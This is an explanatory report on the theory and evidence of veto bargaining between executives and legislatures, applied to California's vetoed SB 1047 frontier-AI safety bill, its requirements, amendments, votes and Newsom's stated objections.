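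Of every 100 governors, 60 make the threat. After hearing it, the legislature can send a bill at 0.8, which 20 of the 60 would sign, or one at 0.5, which 50 would sign. It does better on average by sending the softer bill. Compared with the case where governors make no speeches, vetoes fall from 40 in 100 to 10, and the legislature's average distance from its ideal point falls from 0.52 to 0.35. Matthews calls it ironic that all the remaining vetoes are of the compromise bill.

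Cameron and McCarty draw from the model the predictions that the legislature concedes more after a threat than it would without one, and that some threats are bluffs. With the moderate governor moved back to 0.6, that governor would sign a bill at 1 but bluffs to get 0.5. With the same probabilities, the legislature still sends 0.5 after a threat, although a third of the threats now come from governors who would have signed its ideal bill. The legislature cannot tell which threats are bluffs, because extreme governors make the same threat and would carry it out.

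The division also requires that some governors gain by giving the go-ahead. If the accommodating governor were at 0.7, a bill at 0.5 would be closer to that position than a bill at 1, so this type would threaten too and the legislature would learn nothing. Even when the division is possible, it may not happen, because a legislature that expects empty talk will ignore what governors say, and governors then have no reason to choose their words carefully.

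Matthews proved that statements a governor can make without penalty can lead the legislature to at most two different bills. An example shows why governors can't make finely graded threats. Suppose a severe threat led to a bill at 0.5 and a mild threat led to a bill at 0.7. Only governors with ideal points above 0.6 would choose the mild threat, and all of them would sign anything up to 1.2. The legislature would therefore respond to the mild threat with a bill at 1, and governors would stop making it.

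Kartik and colleagues point out that this kind of talk in effect gives the governor a menu of two bills. They show that a legislature can often do better with the wider menus described earlier, and the governor can gain from them too.

### Threats as pledges

In Matthews's model, threats work because the legislature is unsure what the governor wants. In Ingberman and Yao's rival model (1991), the legislature knows exactly what the governor wants, and a threat works because backing down from it would hurt the governor. *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric* (Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann, 2000) describes both models and compares them with the record of threats by US presidents.

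In Ingberman and Yao's model, the executive announces which bills are acceptable and incurs a penalty for signing any other. The penalty may be fixed or grow with the size of the breach. Suppose a governor at 0.4 would ordinarily sign anything up to 0.8, and breaking a pledge is as bad for the governor as moving policy 0.3 further away. The governor pledges to veto anything above 0.5. Signing a bill at 0.6 would then mean a loss of 0.2 in distance and 0.3 in penalty, a total of 0.5, compared with 0.4 for a veto. The legislature can work this out, so it sends a bill at 0.5. A fixed penalty suits a pledge that anyone can check, such as George H. W. Bush's promise of no new taxes.

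An executive in this model never breaks a pledge. Cameron and colleagues found that presidents often appeared to break theirs. In an estimated 53 percent of the threatened bills they studied, the president signed after Congress met only some of his objections. They concluded that binding pledges exist but are rare, and that Matthews's model fits the record better. This evidence suggests that presidents lose little by breaking a veto threat.

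The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because every president in the sample who threatened to veto a bill and then signed it had won some visible concession. Backing down outright may hurt a president. Jarvis (2016), in *The Bait and Switch*, recalls that after Dwight Eisenhower failed to carry out a threat in 1958, Congress revived proposals that his earlier threats had killed, and he needed several vetoes to restore his credibility. Jarvis doubts Ingberman and Yao's assumption that voters punish a president for backing down, and thinks the president loses standing with legislators instead. If Jarvis is right, a promise can bind a governor even if few voters have heard of it, as long as legislators remember it.

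### Words that come with the veto

Neither model covers a bill that returns after a veto, so applying them to veto messages is an extension. Cameron and colleagues excluded such bills from their test because an earlier veto may affect how much legislators believe a later veto threat. The classification of reasons below and the inferences from it are informal arguments, except where a result comes from a named model.

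A veto is better evidence of what a governor wants than anything in the message explaining it, because a governor who vetoes a bill accepts the status quo for a while and may end the effort to change it.

A governor's stated reasons are also less informative after a veto, because the veto can rule out an accommodating governor. In Matthews's model, the legislature learns from a threat because an accommodating governor would have said something else. But if the legislature has just sent its ideal bill, an accommodating governor would have signed it. A governor who vetoed it wants either a softer bill or no bill, and neither kind of governor gains by admitting to being flexible.

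In the earlier two-type example, with a breakdown probability of 0.3, the governor's choice of words cannot change what the legislature does next. Half of the governors who veto the first bill are extreme and half are moderates hoping for a softer one. If one wording made a softer bill more likely than another, every moderate would use it. Only extreme governors would use the other wording, so the legislature would recognise them and soften the bill for certain. The moderates would then switch to that wording, which contradicts the assumption that the first one worked better.

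That argument concerns only how much regulation a governor will accept. A veto message can be more useful where the governor benefits from being understood, such as on which part of the bill to change. Long messages often mix three kinds of reason that the legislature needs to treat differently: a complaint about a clause that a redraft could fix, a demand for a procedure such as further study or expert advice, and an objection of principle that no redraft could resolve.

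### A clause that a redraft could fix

When Barack Obama vetoed H.R. 1777 in July 2016, he promised to sign the bill if Congress returned it with his concerns addressed. Newsom similarly described the narrower extensions he wanted in his message on hospital earthquake standards. A drafter can infer from such a message that the executive would sign some version of the bill, and roughly what that version would contain.

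Suppose a bill has a liability provision and an audit requirement, and the governor would accept the audit requirement but not the liability provision. If the governor complained only about the audits, the legislature would send the bill back with the liability provision still in it. The governor therefore has good reason to be honest about the worst clause, but less reason to be honest about how much must change, because complaining about both provisions may get both removed. The veto message is a better guide to what the governor dislikes most than to which changes are necessary.

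Omissions are informative for the same reason. In *The Presidential Veto*, Cameron writes of veto threats that "silence implies consent." Likewise, a governor who had nothing to lose by objecting to a provision, but did not object, can probably accept it. The inference is weaker when the message is short, because the governor may have given only the decisive objection.

Research on presidents' veto threats gives some support to the idea that naming a clause works. In *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress*, Guenther and Kernell (2021) find that threats ward off about half of the provisions they target, and reject the view that threats are nearly uninformative. They argue that threats work partly because they help the president's allies in both chambers coordinate, an effect that Matthews's model leaves out. A veto message could also help legislators who already had doubts about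 a clause to coordinate.

A recalcitrant governor has an incentive to avoid giving this sort of reason, because the legislature might make the change. The governor would then have to sign an unwanted law or break a promise that legislators can easily check. The risk is smaller for a governor who is about to leave office or who expects the bill's supporters to reject the change.

A strategic veto is harder to detect. Ali and colleagues discuss Obama's promise when they explain such vetoes. A governor may dislike a clause and still prefer the whole bill to no law. The legislature can then learn from the veto message which change the governor wants, but not whether the governor would have signed the bill without that change.

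### An objection of principle

Newsom objected that the organic waste bill duplicated existing efforts, which left the bill's author little to revise. A legislature that believes such an objection should drop the subject or wait for another governor. A governor who would accept a compromise therefore takes a risk by raising it.

The moderate governor at 0.6, who vetoes a bill at 1 in the hope of getting 0.5, wants to seem extreme but not recalcitrant. If the legislature decides that the governor is extreme, it sends the softer bill, which is only 0.1 from the governor's ideal point. If it decides that the governor is recalcitrant, it gives up and the status quo remains, 0.6 away. That is worse for the governor than signing the first bill, which would have left policy 0.4 away.

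Trager (2013) makes a similar argument about threats between states in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*. A state that makes a large demand risks getting nothing when it could have had a compromise, so it takes that risk only if the large concession matters enough to it. By analogy, a governor who rejects a bill's whole approach gives stronger evidence of real opposition than one who complains about a clause. The parallel is loose, because a governor who wants no law at all is honest in rejecting the whole approach but loses nothing if the legislature gives up.

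### A demand for more study

When a governor asks for expert advice or more evidence, the drafter learns little about what the text should say. The usual models assume that governors know their own ideal points, an assumption that may be wrong for a new technical subject. Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023), in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, assume instead that neither side knows the vetoer's ideal point and that the proposer can commission a study to learn more about it.

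In the main model, the vetoer's loss is the squared distance between the policy and the vetoer's ideal point. A governor with this loss signs a bill if it is no more than twice his or her expected ideal point. If the ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, its expected value is 0, so the governor will veto any bill that adds regulation.

The legislature now commissions a study that will show only whether the governor's ideal point is above or below −1/3. Two times in three, it is above. The expected ideal point is then 1/3, halfway between −1/3 and 1, and the governor will sign a bill at 2/3. One time in three, it is below, and no bill can pass. The study therefore gives the legislature a two-in-three chance of a fairly strong law, when without it no bill would pass.

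A more precise study would serve the legislature less well. If both sides learned the governor's exact ideal point, the average policy would be 0.375, compared with 0.44 under the vaguer study. The vaguer study leaves open the possibility that the governor wants a great deal of regulation. This raises her expected ideal point, so she accepts more regulation even in cases where a precise study would have shown that she wants slightly less than the status quo.

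Evidence helps the legislature most when the two sides start far apart. If the governor's ideal point is certain to be above the status quo, Kim and colleagues find that a legislature that dislikes risk does best without a study, because it can already get a bill at twice the expected ideal point. That result assumes the governor's loss is the squared distance between the bill and the governor's ideal point. If the loss is proportional to distance, as in the earlier examples, a study can help even when both sides are sure to want more regulation.

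The legislature also has to commit to the study's design and to reporting the result honestly. If it learned the answer privately and then told the governor, the governor would have no reason to believe it, because the legislature wants the same law whatever the answer is. Even if the legislature cannot lie about the findings, being able to withhold them usually prevents the best outcome. Independent experts can solve this problem if the bill's supporters cannot edit their report.

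Under the best study in this model, a veto happens only when the evidence has shown that no bill would suit both sides, so the legislature has no reason to try again. A favourable report is a reason to bring a bill back. The model does not fit California exactly, because Newsom, not the Legislature, convened the experts after the SB 1047 veto. A governor who is unsure of the right policy would want the most precise study, which may not be the one that suits the legislature. A governor who has already decided might choose experts likely to agree.

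A governor may also request a study as a way to delay a law without openly opposing it. The request carries little risk for the governor if it has no deadline, but more if independent experts must publish their findings by a set date, because the findings may support the bill and leave the governor without an excuse. A drafter can therefore learn more from the deadline and the experts' independence than from the request itself. A study with a deadline also keeps the subject on the agenda, which lowers the breakdown probability. That suits a governor who vetoed strategically just as much as one who was honestly unsure, so even a serious study doesn't rule out a strategic veto.

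### Reasons written for other readers

A veto message is public, so voters can read it too. Cameron and McCarty describe a model by Groseclose and McCarty in which voters are unsure how extreme the executive is. An opposition legislature sends bills that it expects an extreme executive to veto, because each veto lowers the executive's standing with voters. The model does not include veto messages, but it suggests why a governor might present a deep disagreement as a technical one. The argument applies only if the legislature and the governor have conflicting electoral interests, which were less likely in Sacramento, where one party controlled both branches.

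A governor who is bargaining with the legislature wants to exaggerate the disagreement, and one who is worried about voters may want to play it down. A drafter who doesn't know which concern is stronger can't tell whether the real disagreement is smaller or larger than the governor says. Praise for a bill's aims is weak evidence because it commits the governor to nothing and almost any governor might offer it. Newsom's agreement that California should act before a catastrophe was a statement of this kind. He also committed to work with legislators on another approach, and they could check whether he did.

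## What do past vetoes show about the bills that follow them?

Political scientists have tested these models mainly on US presidents since 1945. Their studies support the prediction that Congress softens a vetoed bill before passing it again. The studies reach different conclusions about whether vetoes happen because Congress misjudges the president, and they contain little evidence on executives whose own party controls the legislature, as Newsom's did.

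### Vetoed bills that returned

Cameron's book *Veto Bargaining* (2000) covers 434 presidential vetoes from 1945 to 1992. The vast majority of vetoes concern trivial bills, so a simple count would be misleading. In June 1947, for example, President Harry Truman vetoed both the Taft-Hartley Act, a landmark labour law that Congress enacted over his objection, and a bill for the relief of one child's guardian. Cameron graded bills by importance, using newspaper coverage and a yearly almanac of Congress. Presidents vetoed only about 2 percent of bills overall, but up to 20 percent of very important ones under divided government, when the other party held at least one house of Congress. Cameron (2000), in *Explaining the Patterns*, reports that under one-party government the chance of a veto did not rise with a bill's importance.

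Congress sometimes revises a vetoed bill and passes it again, producing what Cameron calls a veto chain. He found that chains were fairly common but short, and mostly involved major legislation. Lesser bills usually failed after a veto, which he attributes to the difficulty of securing time for another debate and vote. The pattern matches the models' assumption that bargaining over important bills is unlikely to break down after a veto.

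Cameron first looked for concessions by reading the legislative history of each bill that returned after a veto. Wikisum's *Cameron* reports that 80 percent of repassed bills contained some sort of concession, but it is a set of notes by anonymous graduate students, and the site hosting them does not vouch for their accuracy. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, though Cameron confirms in his own summaries that concessions were common.

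*Testing the Models* (Cameron 2000) checked the result against roll-call votes because legislative histories can be ambiguous. The check places legislators on a left–right line based on all their votes, then finds each bill's cut-point, the point that best separates supporters from opponents. A legislator at the cut-point is indifferent between the bill and the status quo, so if legislators prefer the policy closer to them, the cut-point lies halfway between the two.

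With the status quo at 0, a tough bill at 1 has a cut-point of 0.5, and a soft bill at 0.5 has a cut-point of 0.25. The soft bill gains the votes of legislators between 0.25 and 0.5. The status quo stays fixed while Congress revises a vetoed bill, so if the cut-point moves toward the president, the bill has moved twice as far in the same direction. Cameron found that such movement was common and apparently substantial. The method can't show which provisions Congress changed.

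A concession may also be meant for legislators rather than the president. Truman vetoed Republican tax cuts three times in 1947 and 1948. A review of Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* recounts that by the time Congress had a package that could win an override, it had conceded 15 percent of the cut for the wealthiest Americans. Because the package needed enough votes for an override, that change had to satisfy wavering legislators.

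Some vetoed bills return almost unchanged. *New Directions in Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and Gibson, 2020) describes Congress passing virtually the same doomed legislation many times, and explains this as a way for politicians to show loyalty to their supporters.

Cameron also tested the prediction that vetoes of important bills become less likely just before a deadline, in this case a presidential election. Cameron and McCarty report very substantial support for his predictions about both concessions and deadlines. Scheduling could produce part of the deadline effect, though. Sponsors of controversial bills usually try to pass them early enough in a session to leave time for an override, so fewer remain at the end.

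### What Congress changes after a threat

Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann studied how Congress changes bills that presidents threaten to veto. From 2,284 bills of at least ordinary importance that Congress passed between 1945 and 1992, they took all 162 that presidents vetoed and a random sample of 281 that presidents signed. Presidents had threatened to veto 106 of these 443 bills. For each threatened bill, coders identified the president's objections and checked whether the final text had changed to address them. Two coders worked independently and agreed on 91 percent of their judgements about concessions.

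| Concession after the threat | President signed | Veto stood | Congress overrode veto | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27 | 6 | 33 |
| Some objections met | 27 | 29 | 7 | 63 |
| All objections met | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

These counts understate how often Congress made concessions, because the study included every vetoed bill but only a fraction of the signed ones. Corrected for this, Cameron and colleagues' estimates imply that Congress made no visible concession on about 11 percent of threatened bills, compared with 31 percent in the raw counts. Partial concessions were often enough for a signature, but presidents still vetoed 36 of the 63 bills that contained them.

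The study left out bills that never passed, and most threatened bills never pass. *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* counts 844 bills, excluding spending bills, that presidents threatened to veto between 1985 and 2016. Of these, 186 (22 percent) reached the president, compared with 42 percent of unthreatened bills that had passed one chamber. Threats can't explain the whole gap, because presidents threaten the most contested bills. Presidents signed 133 of the 186 and vetoed the rest, and Congress overrode eight of those vetoes.

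The earlier finding that threats ward off about half of the provisions they target comes from those 186 bills, so it describes how Congress revises a bill it still intends to pass. Guenther and Kernell found that targeted provisions disappeared far more often than similar ones that presidents had not threatened. The House was more likely to pass provisions the president disliked, and the Senate was more likely to accommodate him. Guenther and Kernell attribute some of the threats' influence to chamber rules that give the president's party a say even when it is in the minority. Newsom's allies did not need such rules because his party had the majority in both houses.

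Cameron and McCarty also describe Evans and Ng's study of veto threats under Presidents Bill Clinton and George W. Bush. The study strongly supported Matthews's model but also found signs that some threats were part of a public contest over blame.

### Did Congress know that a veto was coming?

In some models, the legislature doesn't know which bills the president will sign, and a veto means it misjudged. In Groseclose and McCarty's model, legislators expect the veto and want voters to blame the president for it. Gilmour tested the two theories with newspaper reports in *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes*. If the first theory is right, reporters should have been unsure, when a bill passed, whether the president would veto it.

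Gilmour examined six Congresses, from 1987 to 1992 and from 1995 to 2000, all under divided government. He looked for news stories written as each bill cleared Congress, and set aside 23 vetoed bills that were minor or had no useful coverage. Reporters or their sources had treated 30 of the remaining vetoes as certain. In another 17 cases, the president had threatened a veto and nobody had reported any wavering. Only 13 vetoes, or 17 percent, followed reports of real doubt. Most of the vetoes outside these three groups involved bills with enough support for an override.

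To check how often presidents signed bills that newspapers had expected them to veto, Gilmour also classified 86 fairly important and controversial bills that became law in the same Congresses. Reporters had called a veto certain for none of them, and only one was under a veto threat at final passage, so a threat at that stage almost always meant a veto.

The result is a serious problem for the models that assume an uncertain legislature, but it does not show that Congress knew all of the president's preferences. Legislators can be sure the president will veto a bill and still not know how much they must soften it to get a signature. They may also have learned the president's intentions only after settling most of the text.

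Gilmour judged that 28 of the vetoes, more than a third, were plausible attempts to embarrass the president. He reports that Cameron found only five clear examples from 1945 to 1992. Part of the difference comes from their standards. Gilmour asked whether a veto was predictable and whether the issue could help the majority party. Cameron looked for signs such as a prominent bill passed shortly before a presidential election, on a party-line vote too narrow for an override. In his 2012 article, Cameron argued that such vetoes occur but are unusual, because most vetoes are too obscure for voters to notice.

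Under either theory, the second bill can be softer. Gilmour found 12 cases between the 1950s and 2000 in which one president vetoed two bills on very similar subjects. In seven, observers had predicted both vetoes. The best case for real learning is a pair of housing bills in 1959. President Dwight Eisenhower's administration never clearly threatened a veto, and Congress scaled the bill back after each of his two vetoes until he signed the third version. But a majority may also pass an uncompromising bill to make a point to voters, and then a milder one it had been willing to accept all along. A concession after a veto is therefore weak evidence that the legislature learned anything from the veto.

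The blame theory has some support from opinion polls. Groseclose and McCarty found that between 1956 and 1992, presidents' approval ratings fell after major vetoes under divided government, but not after minor vetoes or when one party held both branches. One party holds both branches in Sacramento, which is a further reason to doubt that the theory explains vetoes there.

Laboratory experiments suggest a reason for a veto that neither theory includes. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. People often reject small offers, although any amount is better than none. Cameron and McCarty caution that the game resembles only part of veto bargaining, and they knew of little or no experimental work on vetoes themselves.

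### Concessions over a term

McCarty used presidential support scores, which measure how often Congress votes the way the president wants, to test his prediction of an early honeymoon. Cameron and McCarty report that the scores fell over a president's term under divided government but not when the president's party controlled Congress.

Support scores are an indirect measure, because a president can lose more votes without any change in what the bills contain. *Veto Power and Legislation* (McCarty and Poole, 1995) instead used roll-call votes to estimate the positions of bills, the status quo and the president between 1961 and 1986, then measured how far each bill was from the president's position. According to Cameron and McCarty, this evidence also pointed to a honeymoon. McCarty and Poole found strong support for the basic model, in which a legislature makes take-it-or-leave-it offers,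 but rejected several of its predictions. They thought these failures might be due to presidents' influence over which bills Congress considers, or to Congress's uncertainty about presidents.

The lack of any decline under one-party control is the more relevant finding for California. It gives little reason to expect that legislators would concede less in the AI bills of 2026 just because Newsom was near the end of his term.

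### Do the stated reasons predict the changes?

No study appears to have checked, provision by provision, which objections in a set of veto messages the next bill met. The closest research is on written veto threats. Since 1985, the White House has sent Congress formal statements of its position on pending bills. According to Kernell's *Veto Rhetoric*, every veto threat in these statements proposes alternative provisions or wording that would allow the president to sign the bill. Such a threat resembles a veto message that names a clause to redraft, and Guenther and Kernell's results suggest that Congress often makes such changes.

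The comparison is imperfect because a veto threat comes while Congress is still considering the bill and can remove one provision in days and keep the rest. After a veto, the bill's author has to win every vote again, and may decide to change much more than the executive asked for.

The wording of past veto threats also indicated how serious the White House's objections were. The Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* (2020) distinguishes statements that the president intended to veto a bill from statements that advisers would recommend a veto. Among threatened bills that Congress passed anyway, the presidents more often vetoed those that had drawn the first, firmer kind of statement.

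Historians have found veto messages harder to interpret. Many believed that presidents before Andrew Jackson, who took office in 1829, vetoed bills mainly on constitutional grounds, partly because their messages often gave constitutional reasons. Others replied that many of these objections disguised disagreements about policy. McCarty (2002), in *Presidential Vetoes in the Early Republic*, calls the evidence mixed. George Washington's second veto, for example, combined a technical complaint about soldiers' pay with the argument that the frontier needed the cavalry companies Congress wanted to disband.

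McCarty therefore examined what Congress passed as well as what presidents wrote. If early presidents really had refused to veto bills over policy, the House should have passed bills they opposed more often before 1829 than afterwards, but it did not. Similarly, a modern governor's decisions on later bills can help show whether the objection stated in a veto message was the real one.

### What does not carry over to California

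Almost all of this evidence concerns presidents, and most of it comes from divided government. When Cameron surveyed the field in the late 2000s, he noted that researchers had compared states less than one might expect. Every president has had a veto, but states let researchers compare executives with different powers.

Only 12 of the 106 veto-threatened bills in Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann's sample came from periods of one-party control. Congress made partial concessions on six of them and none on the other six. Twelve bills are too few to support a conclusion about how a legislature treats an executive of its own party.

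Vetoes under one-party control are more common in California than in Washington. Since 1950, presidents have averaged about 3.5 vetoes per two-year Congress when their party controlled it and just over 12 under divided government, not counting pocket vetoes and vetoes of bills for the benefit of individuals. Newsom vetoed 123 bills in 2025 alone, so a veto of an ordinary bill in Sacramento is weaker evidence of serious conflict than a president's veto of a bill from his own party.

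The models do not fully explain the federal pattern either. Cameron reports that the ideological distance between the president and Congress predicts the number of vetoes in a Congress very poorly, while the opposition's share of House seats predicts it much better. Under divided government, each percentage point above half is associated with about one more veto. Seat share has no direct role in the usual models, and Cameron considers the reason for the association unclear.

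Overrides have also been more common in Congress than in California. Between 1945 and 1992, Congress attempted to override about half of the vetoes it had a chance to override, and about 80 percent of those on major bills under divided government. About 45 percent of attempts succeeded. Some federal concessions, like those on Truman's tax bills, were meant to win enough votes for an override. California legislators have had almost no chance of overriding a veto, so a change that answers a governor's objection is more likely to be aimed at winning the governor's signature.

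Comparing a vetoed bill with its successor is also harder when they belong to different sessions, as SB 1047 and SB 53 do. Between those sessions, voters filled every Assembly seat and half of the Senate seats. A softer bill could reflect the new members' views, or changes in AI and the industry, as well as the veto. The family leave bills that President George H. W. Bush vetoed in two successive Congresses show that a vetoed proposal can survive an election in Washington, but they are a poor model for California because Gilmour classes both as likely attempts to embarrass him.

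Cameron's roll-call method would be difficult to apply to California's AI bills. It relies on an unchanged status quo and on enough opposing votes to locate the cut-point between supporters and opponents, but most of the bills Newsom vetoed in 2024 had passed by wide margins. Comparing the text of a vetoed bill with the text of the bill that followed it is more informative.

The 80 percent figure describes only vetoed bills that returned. If 30 of 100 vetoed bills came back and 24 of those contained a concession, concessions would appear in 80 percent of the returning bills but follow only 24 percent of the vetoes. Returning bills are also not a random sample, because a sponsor has more reason to try again when a compromise looks possible. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener could not have learned from the federal record how likely a milder law was. The record did suggest that a second bill,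 if one passed, would probably contain some concession.

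## What did SB 1047 require, and why did Newsom say he vetoed it?

SB 1047 was already a compromise when it reached Newsom in September 2024. The Legislature had amended it ten times, and the August amendments removed a proposed regulator and narrowed the state's power to sue. Newsom's objections were mostly about which models the bill covered and what evidence supported it. He did not mention liability, audits or the shutdown requirement.

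### What the final text required

The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Under its final text, a fine-tuned version of such a model counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

Many of the duties began before training. The developer had to protect the model from theft and misuse, including by skilled and well-funded hackers. It had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown," which meant stopping the training and operation of every copy under its control. This requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and were running.

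The bill also required the developer to write a "safety and security protocol" explaining how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, how it would account for later modifications to the model, and when it would order a shutdown. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer had to make senior staff responsible for compliance and publish a redacted copy of the protocol.

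Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The developer itself judged whether the risk was unreasonable, and if it was, could not release the model or use it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues stressed that SB 1047 created no licensing regime, and called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

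From 2026, the bill would have required the developer to have an independent auditor check its compliance each year and to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior executive would also have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance for the Attorney General. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its output). A failure of important controls or a model acting without a user's request would also have counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

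The bill also covered companies that ran large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the company had to record who the customer was and how they paid, and assess whether the customer planned to train such a model. It also had to be able to shut down the computing resources that customer was using.

SB 1047 would have protected employees from retaliation for taking concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. This protection would also have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. It would have applied to warnings about smaller models too, if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

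Each year under the bill, the Government Operations Agency, part of the governor's administration, would update the computing thresholds, set binding rules for auditors and issue safety guidance. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have to approve all of these. The governor would appoint five members, subject to Senate confirmation, and legislative leaders would appoint the other four. In Kartik and colleagues' model of delegation, discretion of this kind makes a bill easier for an executive to accept. But it would have been worth less to Newsom personally, because the agency's first rules were due by 1 January 2027, near the end of his term.

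A separate part of the bill would have set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others who lacked enough computing power. That part would have taken effect only if the state budget funded it.

The Attorney General would enforce the law. The largest penalties, up to 10 or 30 percent of the computing cost of training, applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer failed to publish its protocol but caused no such harm or threat, the Attorney General could ask a court to order publication but could not seek these penalties. Cluster operators faced much smaller fines, up to $50,000 for a first violation. The bill also voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to its customers.

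### Concessions before the veto

*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047, describes the bill as it stood in April. That version already required developers to adopt safeguards and created the Frontier Model Division, a new office in the Department of Technology, to oversee them.

Some amendments made the bill stricter. In June, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed removing a "limited duty exemption," which would have excused developers from most duties for models they had good reason to think were safe. It also proposed putting the Frontier Model Division under a board and adding a requirement for third-party audits from 2028. The final text moved the start of the audits up to 2026.

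Industry pressure had more effect in August. In July, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had sent a letter offering support if Wiener amended the bill. It wanted him to replace detailed rules enforced before any harm occurred with a system that deterred companies from causing harm. On 15 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved a package of amendments. Nathan Calvin explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the groups that sponsored the bill. He attributes most of them to "stakeholders" and seldom says which ones, so it is not always clear who asked for which change.

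The amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division and moved its most important tasks to the Government Operations Agency. Calvin says stakeholders were worried about excessive overhead, while Anthropic objected that the division's guidance would be too rigid for a young field.

Earlier versions of SB 1047 required "reasonable assurance" that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk. The amended bill required "reasonable care," which Calvin defines as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. He justifies the change by saying that models can behave unexpectedly and developers cannot foresee every harm, but he does not say who requested it. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* concludes that the change probably made the bill less rigorous but gave developers more legal certainty, because courts have applied the reasonable care standard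 for centuries.

Civil penalties now required actual harm or an imminent threat, in line with Anthropic's main request. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction before any harm occurred. KQED's *California Blinks* (2024) therefore goes too far in reporting that Wiener had eliminated suits over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.

Developers no longer had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury requires knowingly stating something false, so critics had exaggerated when they claimed that an honest mistake about a model's safety could send someone to prison. Removing the clause barely weakened the bill, because existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency still applied.

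Some smaller changes helped start-ups and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to download and modify. After start-ups and larger companies complained, Wiener dropped a rule requiring uniform prices. He also wrote the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning into the bill so that no agency could lower it. Other August changes made the bill stricter. It now required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, not just send them to the state, and it made the rules for auditors binding.

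Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had proposed. It believed the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs, but was not certain. Wiener had not addressed its objections to the checks on computing customers, the short deadline for incident reports and the breadth of the whistleblower protections. It also remained uneasy about injunctions and the agency's power over audits. The bill that Newsom vetoed contained all of these provisions.

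Anthropic wanted Wiener's bill to combine transparency provisions with a stronger incentive, such as liability for catastrophes. It warned that if companies only had to disclose their safety plans, they could adopt very weak ones and face nothing worse than public disapproval.

The concessions addressed objections from companies, academics and other legislators, but it was harder to know whether they addressed Newsom's. Wiener told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his while the bill was moving through the Legislature, although Newsom had met some of its fiercest opponents, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. TheWrap's *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence ‘Safety’ Bill* reports that Newsom told a technology conference in September that the bill would have a "chilling effect on the industry," but the Legislature had already passed it by then. In Matthews's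 model, a veto threat comes early enough for the legislature to respond. By Wiener's account, the Legislature had no such warning and had to guess what Newsom would sign.

### The votes and the two camps

Opposition grew even as Wiener softened the bill. The votes below come from FastDemocracy's record.

| Date in 2024 | Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
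| 21 May | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Full Senate, on the Assembly's amendments | 30 | 9 |

In the final votes, SB 1047 received 30 votes in the Senate, where an override needed 27, and 48 in the Assembly, where an override needed 54. Because 15 Assembly members had not voted, an override was arithmetically possible.

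The bill divided the AI industry. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Other supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed, but public commentary now can assist*, labour unions, more than 180 artists, the National Organization for Women and several start-ups. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, as did the signatories of NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), who complained that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. On 15 August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, also asked Newsom to veto the bill. Roll Call's *Members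 of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their argument that developers of open-source software cannot reasonably be expected to control everything users do with it.

Votes against the bill may have grown partly because some opponents began paying attention late. Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House science committee, told Wiener on 7 August that she rarely commented on state bills and had not expected this one to move quickly. In a later letter to the Assembly's speaker, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) supported the whistleblower protections and CalCompute and praised the new requirement to publish safety information, but they still opposed the bill as a whole after the August amendments.

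### Coverage by size and cost

In his veto message, Newsom questioned whether the threshold for regulation should depend on the cost and computing power of a model or on its "actual risks." The bill did use only cost and computing power to decide which models to cover, but its requirements for those models addressed risk. Developers had to test covered models for dangerous capabilities, and the ban on release applied only if the risk was unreasonable.

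Starting with computing power was also practical because several duties applied before training, when there was no model to test. A developer can estimate the cost and computing power of a training run in advance, but knows much less about what the finished model will be able to do.

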